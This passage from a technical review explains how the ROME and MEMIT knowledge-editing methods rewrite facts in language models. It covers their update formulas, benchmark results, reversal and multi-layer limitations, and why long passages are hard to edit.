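They also argue that $C$ is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. But low average similarity doesn't rule out a few close neighbours. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys resembled those of CounterFact subjects, and found many. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about another basketball player, Kobe Bryant. Their similarity measure includes $C^{-1}$, however, so the search doesn't show how many of these neighbours would remain close without it.

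The problem may also be smaller for a single ROME edit than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues found that edits storing one fact about a subject could withstand a shift of about 93 units before the answer failed, well above the 26.1 they observed. The limit was about 23 units for edits storing several facts.

### Finding the value before changing any weights

ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training, but applies it to one vector and leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers run the prompt and replace the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$. They then adjust $z$ repeatedly to reduce this quantity:

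$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's probabilities when $z$ replaces the layer's output, and $P$ is the unchanged model's probabilities. The first term is small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ a high probability after the prompt $p$, again with random prefixes before the prompt. For the Curie edit, $o^*$ is "medicine" and $p$ is "Pierre Curie's area of work is".

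The second term limits what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, a change in what kind of thing the subject is. It uses a prompt $p'$ of the form "Pierre Curie is a" and penalizes $z$ if the model's continuations differ from the original ones. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The aim is to change Curie's field while the model still describes him as a person and a scientist.

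The search takes at most 20 steps. ROME calculates $\Lambda$ and changes the matrix only after the search finishes, in a single step. Fine-tuning instead uses gradient descent to change the weights themselves. In ROME, the search determines the content of the edit, and the formula stores it with the least disturbance. The value can be any vector from which the later layers produce the right word, even if it resembles nothing the model had stored about medicine. A full edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU. Learned editors such as MEND take about a tenth of a second, but they first need hours or days of training.

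The second term does not always prevent drift. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office, though in another it still described *Sonic Drift 2* as a game. GPT-J handled the same edit better, and Meng and colleagues suggest that its larger capacity may be the reason.

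### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, restoring the model after each edit. Their fine-tuning baseline trained the second MLP matrix of one layer on the new statement. A constrained version also capped how much each weight could change.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
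|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
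| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Every method in the table could make the model prefer the new object after the original prompt. All except ROME failed on rewordings of the prompt or spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects, and MEND did both. ROME lost only 2.7 points of specificity in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. Its lead was smaller on zsRE, where it reached 99.8% efficacy but generalized less well than versions of KE and MEND trained on that dataset.

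The result has held up in other models. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 facts in Llama-2 7B, using the corrected code from *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), and measured 100.0% efficacy, 96.7% generalization and 80.8% specificity.

The generalization scores only compare the new object with the old one, and ROME scores lower under a stricter rule. In GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points after the original prompt, but by only 62.7 after rewordings. Yan and colleagues required the new answer to be the most probable one, and found that ROME passed only 63.8% of reworded prompts in Llama-2 7B. The rewordings may also have differed, but much of the difference from 96.7% probably comes from the scoring rule.

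To test whether the choice of an MLP matrix mattered, Meng and colleagues also tried constrained fine-tuning on the attention weights of layer 33. After each method was used to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, both edited models gave the new location for the original prompt. When asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention wrote about France and the French Revolution, while the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. The two methods differ in more than the weights they change, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the MLP layer.

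For 50 made-up facts, fifteen volunteers also compared text from GPT-2 XL edited with ROME to text from GPT-2 XL edited with constrained fine-tuning. They judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's, but judged the fine-tuned model's text more fluent 1.3 times as often as ROME's. This difference in fluency did not show up in the automatic scores, which were nearly identical at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

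### The old fact under the new one

ROME adds a matrix to $W$ and deletes nothing. Yan and colleagues describe an edit as a patch that counters the old value but leaves it in place. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this from the edited weights. When they split each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL into rank-one components, the largest was almost parallel to the ROME update, with a similarity of 0.98.

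Youssef and colleagues removed that one component, without using any information about the edit, and restored the model's original answer for 87% of 310 edits. Removing the top eleven components restored it for 94.5%. The best rates in other models were 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B, where the update is less prominent among the large components. In a separate test, they trained a model to name the new object from the edited matrix alone, and it was right for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model.

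A ROME edit is therefore easy to detect and often reversible. Other layers could have supplied the old fact once the edit was removed, so the recovered answers do not show that the fact was stored in the edited matrix.

### One fact, in one direction

Meng and colleagues list several limits of ROME. Each edit stores one key-value pair, so it handles only one fact. Making many edits to the same model eventually damages it.

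Edits also work in only one direction, so a statement and its reverse need two separate edits. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of this limitation in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, and later extended their tests to newer models. For an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the forward prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" They kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the edit. The last column is for IKE, an in-context editing method that puts worked examples in the prompt.

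| Model | ROME, forward | ROME, reverse | ROME, reverse yes/no | IKE, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.0 | 3.6 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 99.8 | 0.3 | 31.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 98.1 | 0.3 | 35.7 | 48.2 |

ROME did better on yes/no questions such as "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", but the correct answer was always yes, so an edit that only made the model more likely to answer yes would also raise the score.

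The update formula explains why the edit fails on the reverse question. An edit about Paris affects a prompt to the extent that the prompt contains a key similar to the one for Paris. "What is the capital of England?" does not mention Paris, so the edit has almost no effect on it. This dependence on similar keys also protects other subjects from the edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about diffusion language models, whose design allows them to represent a fact in both directions. An update fitted to one key can still fail on the reverse question in these models.

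Ordinary training has the same weakness. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and mentions ROME's one-way edits as circumstantial evidence. But in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of relations and found that edits to some of them carried over to the reverse fact. Those models had come to represent relations in a bilinear form, roughly a matrix that links subject and object and can be used in either direction. This suggests that the one-way effect depends on how a model represents relations as well as on the editor.

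### Plausible guesses after a successful edit

Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, the model still guesses, producing plausible claims that have no basis in evidence. The edited GPT-2 XL did this when it credited a vaccine to Pierre Curie. This may be partly because the search for the value rewards one new answer and restrains the completions of one short prompt, but does not control what else the model writes about the subject.

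After one edit, GPT-2 XL described the musician Garth Knox as a native of Frankfurt. It also wrote that he lived there, had studied philosophy at the University of Frankfurt and held a doctorate from Tübingen, none of which was in the edit. In the human test, another edit made the model describe the ice hockey player Marián Hossa as a baseball player, and it added that he was the first African-American in the big leagues. All three volunteers who read that text ranked it most consistent with the new fact and most fluent, since their instructions asked about those two qualities, not whether the other statements were true.

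## Writing thousands of facts: MEMIT's update across several layers

ROME stores one key-value pair by changing one layer, while MEMIT stores a batch of pairs in one calculation and divides the change among several layers. To make this possible, Meng and colleagues dropped ROME's requirement that the new pair be stored exactly, so a MEMIT edit usually delivers only part of the calculated change.

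### The batch update

Let the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ be the keys and values that a layer already stores, and let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and target values of the new facts. MEMIT looks for a matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps the total squared error on both sets small:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

ROME minimizes only the error on old facts and requires the new key-value pair to be stored exactly. In MEMIT, an error on a new fact counts the same as an error on an old one.

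The best $\hat{W}$ satisfies the normal equations, the standard condition for a least-squares solution. With $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$, they are

$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

As with ROME, Meng and colleagues assume that training made $W$ optimal for the old pairs, so $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this equation leaves

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = (V_1 - WK_1)K_1^\top$$

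Now let $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$ and $R = V_1 - WK_1$. Each column of $R$ is the residual for one fact, the gap between the value it needs and the value the layer produces now. The update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

As in ROME, $C_0$ limits how much the update changes the outputs for common keys. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlap among the new keys. Without it, the updates for facts with similar keys would add together and overshoot their targets.

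### Exact and approximate storage

In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues treat ROME and MEMIT as two solutions to one problem, which they call the preservation-memorization objective. Both methods preserve the layer's outputs for old keys while memorizing new key-value pairs. ROME makes memorization a strict constraint, while MEMIT makes it a second error term. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, thousands of strict constraints would probably conflict or severely damage the model. For example, two facts about one subject have nearly the same key but need different values.

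The two-dimensional ROME example shows what the compromise costs. It had $C_0 = \text{diag}(1, 4)$, the key $k = (1, 1)$ and the residual $(1, -1)$. MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 5\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{4}{9} & \tfrac{1}{9}\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by $k$ gives five ninths of the residual, so the layer's output becomes about $(1.56,\ 0.44)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. For any single fact, the general rule is

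$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,R \qquad\qquad s = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$$

In the example, $s$ is 1.25 and the update produces $1.25/2.25$, or about 56%, of the required change. If the old memories had ten times the weight, $s$ would fall to 0.125 and the update would produce only 11%.

| Update | Share of required change | Shift for rare key (1, 0) | Shift for common key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
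| MEMIT | 56% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| MEMIT, old memories weighted ten times more | 11% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The three columns shrink by the same factor because, for a single fact at one layer, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$. This makes the update weaker but no more selective.

In practice the difference is small. Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time, restricting both methods to a single layer. The overall scores for ROME and MEMIT were 89.6 and 89.5 in GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both in GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 in Llama-2 7B. The clearest gap was in Llama-2 7B. MEMIT's generalization there was 91.7%, five points below ROME's, but its specificity was two points higher, which is the pattern a weaker update would produce.

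### The weight on old knowledge

Nobody knows how many keys a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues set

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

They estimate the average $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ as they did for ROME and choose $\lambda$ by hand. Because $K_0K_0^\top$ is a sum over all the old keys, $\lambda$ acts as the number of old keys that the calculation weighs against the new facts. ROME has no such setting, since multiplying its $C$ by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

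For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues use $\lambda = 15{,}000$. Each key has 16,384 entries, and the average of $k^\top\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]^{-1}k$ over the sampled keys always equals that number. A single edit with an average key therefore has $s \approx 1.09$, and one layer's update produces about 52% of the change. These figures are only a rough guide, because subjects' keys may be rarer or more common than average.

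Meng and colleagues found that higher values of $\lambda$ steadily improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalization. The overall score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

### EMMET, a batch version of ROME

Gupta and colleagues also derived an update that stores a whole batch exactly. They call it EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer):

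$$\Delta = R\,D^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1} \qquad\qquad D = K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1$$

With one fact, this is ROME's formula. With many facts, $D$ has one row and one column per fact, and its entries measure how much the keys overlap. Inverting $D$ was numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 to every diagonal entry.

Storing facts exactly with EMMET did not reduce the damage that editing does to a model's general abilities, although Gupta and colleagues had suspected that MEMIT's approximation might cause some of it. In Llama-2 7B, batches of 256 edits with either method reduced performance on four language tasks by similar amounts. The two methods also had almost identical editing scores in batches of up to 10,000 facts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exact storage brings no benefit because the key is itself an approximation, averaged over random prefixes.

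However, the version they tested is not exact. Adding a constant $\alpha$ to the diagonal of $D$ turns EMMET into MEMIT with a different weight on old knowledge:

$$R\,(D + \alpha I)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1} = RK_1^\top(\alpha C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, EMMET gives the same update as MEMIT with $C_0$ reduced to a tenth. In the worked example, this update would deliver 93% of the change. The equivalence also explains another of Gupta and colleagues' findings, that the two methods reach the same best score but EMMET needs a larger weight on preservation. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence about strictly exact batch edits.

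### Spreading the change over layers 3 to 8

Causal tracing of GPT-J suggested that several MLP layers contribute to recalling a fact. Meng and colleagues chose to edit layers 3 to 8, where disabling the MLPs changed the traces most. These layers all add to the same hidden state, so each can supply part of a change. Meng and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that edits are more robust when the weights change less.

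The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each fact, find a target hidden state $z$ for the last subject token at layer 8, the highest edited layer. The search works like ROME's, but it adjusts a vector $\delta$ added to the hidden state instead of replacing the MLP layer's output.
2. Run the subjects through the model and record their keys at layer 3. Also run the edit prompts and record the current hidden state $h$ at layer 8.
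3. Divide each remaining gap $z - h$ by 6, use the results as the columns of $R$, and add the resulting $\Delta$ to layer 3's matrix.
4. Run the model again, since the change to layer 3 alters the keys and hidden states above it. Then update layer 4 in the same way, dividing by 5, and continue up to layer 8, where the divisor is 1.

For fact $i$ at layer $l$, with $L$ as the highest edited layer, the residual is

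$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

These divisors would give every layer an equal share if each update worked perfectly. Layer 3 would close one sixth of the original gap, layer 4 would close a fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is another sixth, and so on.

In GPT-J, the search for $\delta$ takes 25 steps and limits the length of $\delta$ to three quarters of the original hidden state's length. For GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues edit layers 6 to 10 with 20 steps, a limit of three tenths and $\lambda = 20{,}000$.

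Editing more layers within the chosen range improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers or attention did considerably worse. But Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* that some higher layers should also be edited. They tracked the old and new answers through LLaMA-7B on 10,000 prompts and found that the two diverged in the low layers at the last subject token, and again in higher layers at the end of the prompt. Their editor, JEEP, changes both regions and outperformed MEMIT in their tests. The two results are compatible because MEMIT writes only at the last subject token, while JEEP's upper edits use the final token of the prompt.

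### How much of the change reaches the top layer

MEMIT calculates the target at the highest edited layer and assumes that a change in the same direction at a lower layer will reach it largely intact. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 2,000 CounterFact edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the cosine similarity between the change made at each layer and its effect at layer 8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They also recorded how much of the original gap to the target remained after each update.

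| After editing layer | Similarity to effect at layer 8 | Gap left if shares arrived in full | Gap left by MEMIT | Gap left by forward replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

After MEMIT edited all five layers, 36% of the gap remained, compared with 55% after editing only layer 8. The additional layers therefore help, but layers 4 and 5 together closed only 9% of the gap. Removing the divisors reduced the final gap to 23%, but it also made the update to layer 4 move the hidden state further from its target.

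Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found a similar final gap of about 33% in Llama-3-8B using AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT that restricts updates to directions that ordinary keys rarely use. They attribute the gap partly to the update formula, which delivers only about half of each layer's assigned share because it also has to preserve old outputs, and partly to later layers, which weaken and redirect the change. If each of the five layers delivered half its share and nothing else went wrong, about a quarter of the original gap would remain, so the compromise in the formula appears to be the larger cause.

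An edit can still succeed when a large gap remains. According to Chen and colleagues, the search for the target goes beyond what the new answer needs, which leaves a margin for these losses. When they multiplied AlphaEdit's finished updates by different factors, larger updates improved efficacy and generalization but reduced specificity. The best overall score came at 0.9 times the calculated size.

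Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, inserted each layer's share of the change into the model without changing any weights. In three models, the share assigned to the lowest layer raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1, while a target computed separately for that layer raised it by nearly 1. This comparison overstates the problem, since MEMIT gives the lowest layer only a fifth or a sixth of the change and the separate target contains all of it. But Li and colleagues also found that the assigned and separate targets became less similar at lower layers, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' measurements of direction.

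The proposed repairs change how each layer gets its target:

- BLUE, from Li and colleagues, edits only the lowest and highest layers and searches for a separate target at each, which doubles the cost of the search.
- Forward replay, from Liu and colleagues, searches for a target at the lowest layer, then runs the model forward from it to read off matching targets for the layers above. The extra cost is negligible.
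- DOW-KE removes the intermediate targets and optimizes the updates to all the layers together, using the edited model's final answer.

In Liu and colleagues' test, forward replay raised the share of reworded prompts that the model answered exactly from 48.0% to 61.0%, and BLUE raised it to 60.1%. Chen and colleagues found that each layer still produces only about half of its assigned change under forward replay. This is consistent with the last column of the table, where the gap shrinks by roughly half or more at each layer. Because every layer now receives a full target in a suitable direction, repeated partial updates can come close to that target.

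### Results with 10,000 facts

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on CounterFact with between 1 and 10,000 edits and compared it with ROME, which had to write the facts one after another. ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. With small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific. The table gives the results for 10,000 edits. A low fluency score means repetitive text.

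| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
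| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

ROME scored almost exactly 50 on all three tests, the same as choosing randomly between the old and new objects. The similarity between the ROME-edited model's text and reference articles also fell from 29.4 to 3.3. MEND left the model nearly unchanged, and fine-tuning ruined its ability to write. MEMIT stored nearly all the facts but lost about 10 points of specificity in both models.

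On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalization. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by only 0.4 points, though that test does not reliably detect moderate damage. In a smaller demonstration, Meng and colleagues inserted 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. Every editor had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, for example. When a batch of up to 700 facts mixed two relations, the scores were close to the average of the two relations' scores.

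Results from GPT-J may overstate how well MEMIT works in other models. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it could handle batches of 4,096 facts in GPT-J but only 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2 7B. For larger batches, using several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2 7B. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-J as unusually easy to edit and a poor choice for judging editing methods. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts in one batch and let the edited models generate their answers freely. The answers to reworded prompts were exactly right 61.9% of the time in GPT-J and 48.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The usual teacher-forced success rates were much higher, at 91.8% and 78.7%.

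### Running time and precomputation

Writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J took MEMIT 7.44 hours on one GPU, compared with 12.29 hours for ROME, 29 minutes for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for MEND, not counting MEND's training. MEMIT spent 6.54 of those hours searching for target hidden states and 0.90 hours updating the weights. The searches are independent of each other, so a better implementation could run many at once. ROME can't do the same, because each edit starts from the model that the previous edit produced.

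These times exclude the estimate of $C_0$, which in its original form takes about 36 hours for GPT-J's six layers and 40 hours for Llama-2 7B. Gupta and colleagues found in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that most of this work is unnecessary. In GPT-J, the formula needs at least 16,383 keys to have a solution. Using only that many made edits worse, but twice as many gave nearly the same results as the full sample.

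In Llama-2 7B, small samples produced a matrix with no inverse for batches of fewer than ten facts, apparently because the sampled keys were too similar. Gupta and colleagues had to add a small correction to the formula. As a general rule, they recommend a sample ten times the theoretical minimum, which reduces the preparation to a few minutes. They tested this only on single edits and single batches, not on successive batches in the same model.

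## Why an edit made for one fact loses a long passage

Neither ROME nor MEMIT restricts the length of the target. Both search for a value vector that makes the model more likely to produce the text the researcher supplies, whether that is the word "medicine" or a 200-token paragraph. After an edit with a paragraph that long, the model usually writes a fluent answer on the right topic but gets many details wrong. Information can get lost when the researcher chooses a subject, when the search fits one vector to the whole paragraph, when the update writes that vector into the weights, and when the model generates text from it.

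### Following a 200-token target through the edit

A triple has one subject by definition, but a passage may have several or none. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes a record from the AKEW benchmark whose new fact is that Wellington's twin city is Sheffield. Most of the accompanying passage is about Sheffield, including its industrial heritage and history since the 12th century. An edit at "Wellington" attaches all of this to Wellington's key, so the edit should have little effect on a question about Sheffield's history that doesn't mention Wellington. A record from UnKEBench contains a question about how different animals perceive different colours, which has no named subject to edit.

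Once the researcher has chosen a token, the search looks for a single vector $z$ that makes the entire passage probable. If the prompt is $p$ and the passage has $M$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the main part of the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\log P_z[y_t \mid p,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}]$$

With a 200-token target, the same 20 or 25 search steps have to find a vector that makes 200 predictions correct. Both searches use teacher forcing, so each token is predicted from the correct preceding text. Because the loss is an average, it can be low even when a few tokens are badly predicted. *DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that function words and other easy tokens dilute the signal from names, dates and places.

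ROME then stores the vector exactly, but only for an averaged key, so the layer's output for the real prompt differs slightly from that vector. MEMIT makes only part of the intended change. The model can usually still produce a short fact despite these errors, but a vector fitted to 200 tokens may tolerate less error.

Finally, the model has to generate the passage from its own earlier words. The edit acts mainly at the subject, so the stored vector can affect later tokens only through attention, either directly or through the text in between.

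### Small errors over 200 tokens

A model reproduces a passage exactly only if it gets every token right. The probability of this is a product with one factor per token:

$$P[y_1, \dots, y_M \mid p] = \prod_{t=1}^{M} P[y_t \mid p,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}]$$

If every factor has the same value, the chance of an exact copy falls quickly with length:

| Accuracy per token | 5 tokens | 30 tokens | 200 tokens |
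|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 74.0% | 13.4% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 21.5% | 0.0035% |

At 95% accuracy per token, the first mistake comes at about the 20th token on average. A 90% chance of copying a 200-token passage without error requires 99.95% accuracy. An edit can therefore look reliable on short objects but almost never reproduce a paragraph.

The table assumes that errors are spread evenly. An accuracy of 99% means an average of two errors per 200-token passage, but those errors could be spread across every passage or confined to 1% of passages that are entirely wrong. Requiring an exact copy is also stricter than requiring correct facts, since a synonym can leave the facts unchanged. However, the errors tend to fall on the words that carry the facts. Fu and colleagues measured how uncertain the unedited model was about each token of a target and how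 badly the edited model reproduced the text around it. The tokens the model was most uncertain about were the hardest to edit, and they were mostly names, nouns, verbs and other content words.

### How one wrong token leads to false statements

The search optimizes the vector only for predictions that follow correct text. After a wrong token, the model is continuing a text that the vector was not optimized for. Its next words depend on the vector's remaining influence, the words already written and the knowledge in the unchanged weights. The most probable continuation may be an older fact or, if the model has learned nothing relevant, a plausible guess. The model then predicts the rest from text that includes this statement. If the statement is false according to both the stored passage and the facts before the edit, it is a factual hallucination.

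An example from Jiang and colleagues fits this account. One UnKEBench passage describes John Mayne as a journalist with over ten years' experience who has written for The New York Times and The Guardian. After a MEMIT edit, Llama3-8B-Instruct began, like the passage, with "John Mayne is a journalist", but then wrote "and writer" where the passage has "who". It correctly named The Guardian, but replaced The New York Times with the BBC and cited LinkedIn, which the passage never mentions.

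In the other example, the target is an incorrect worked solution to a logarithm problem, which arrives at 3/8. The MEMIT-edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with the same words, then applied a different rule and reached the correct answer, 6. It most likely relied on what it had learned before the edit, so the failed edit gave a better answer than a successful one would have. These examples illustrate the pattern, but Jiang and colleagues selected them, so they don't show how common it is.

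Other experiments measure parts of the process:

- **Support for the old answer.** The higher layers in which Shi and colleagues saw the old and new answers diverge increase the probability of the old answer but not of the new one. ROME and MEMIT leave those layers unchanged.
- **Accumulating errors.** Fu and colleagues found that the errors of AnyEdit, which makes a separate edit for each chunk of a passage, pile up towards the end. Later chunks are as close to their own edits as early ones, so distance from an edit doesn't easily explain the pattern. Earlier mistakes that spread through the text would explain it.
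- **Dependence on the preceding text.** Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages. The models recalled facts from late in a passage much less well than early ones. Putting the earlier text back in front of the question almost restored the probability of the right answer, even though that text did not contain it.

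Zhou and colleagues also analysed a simplified transformer after one training step. When they removed the context, the model returned to its previous associations. Their results concern ordinary training, so they support the account of ROME and MEMIT only indirectly.

Park and Jo found a related failure in the diffusion model LLaDA, using MEMIT-style edits optimized with all the answer's tokens masked. Among edits that predicted the full answer correctly in that state, revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33.1% to 53.4% of cases. An edit can thus work in the state it was optimized for and fail one step later. The parallel is incomplete because ROME and MEMIT use teacher forcing, so their optimization includes every correct beginning of the passage and leaves out only the incorrect ones.

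For ROME and MEMIT, the claim that a single wrong token causes the false statements after it is still an inference. A direct test would be to correct the first wrong token and let the model continue. If the model returned to the passage, that would mean the wrong token had caused the later errors. If it made new mistakes at the same rate, that would mean the vector had never stored the rest of the passage properly.

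### Moving the edit away from the subject

Deng and colleagues argue that passages are difficult partly because they lack a clear subject at which to edit. They cite the KEBench test, where ROME and MEMIT lost accuracy when the edit moved from the subject to the last token of the question. The table shows these results as percentages of correct answers, along with those for reworded questions and for UnKE, which always edits the last token.

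| Editor and position | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, last token | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, last token | 37.6 | 27.1 |
| UnKE, last token | 94.3 | 86.4 |

UnKE's results show that editing at the last token can work, at least for an editor that trains a whole layer to produce the new vector. The experiment also uses only short facts, so it measures the harm from losing the subject but not the effect of length.

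One possible reason for MEMIT's drop is that its formula delivers a smaller share of the required change for common keys. Many questions end with the same token, a question mark, so the key there may be more common than the key for a name. ROME writes the full change whatever the key, so its drop must have another cause.

### Low initial probability and long targets

Jiang and colleagues investigated why edits fail by using MEMIT on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They edited 200 items from each of several categories, including triples, code and mathematical derivations, and compared the success of the edits with the probability that the unedited model assigned to the target. The longer formats started with a low probability and were hard to edit. They conclude that low initial probability may be the fundamental obstacle to editing these formats.

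This test cannot separate the effect of low probability from the effect of length, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token. If a model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. ROME's results on CounterFact, where the new objects start out unlikely, show that low initial probability does not prevent edits to short facts.

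In a second test, Jiang and colleagues cut the same items to different lengths. They added noise to the prompt, as in causal tracing, and measured how much the probability of the target changed. The probability changed less for longer targets, which were also harder to edit. They infer that changing the prompt's hidden states has too little influence on distant tokens.

But adding noise to an unedited model's prompt measures how much the model normally uses the prompt, and an optimized vector may be able to influence the output far more. Some later tokens may also respond weakly because earlier words in the target already make them predictable, so they need little help from the edit. The test is more relevant to details that the earlier words don't imply, such as the name of a newspaper.

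The clearest result is that the performance of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply once targets exceeded about 30 tokens. Jiang and colleagues found this on EditEverything, a benchmark they built that covers news, poetry, code, mathematics and chemistry. A gradual loss of accuracy with each token could produce such a drop even if there is no fixed limit at 30 tokens.

### The efficacy barrier

Jiang and colleagues go further and propose a theoretical limit, the "efficacy barrier" of editing a single token's hidden state. For $N$ prompts $X_i$ with targets $Y_i$, they give the upper bound on success as

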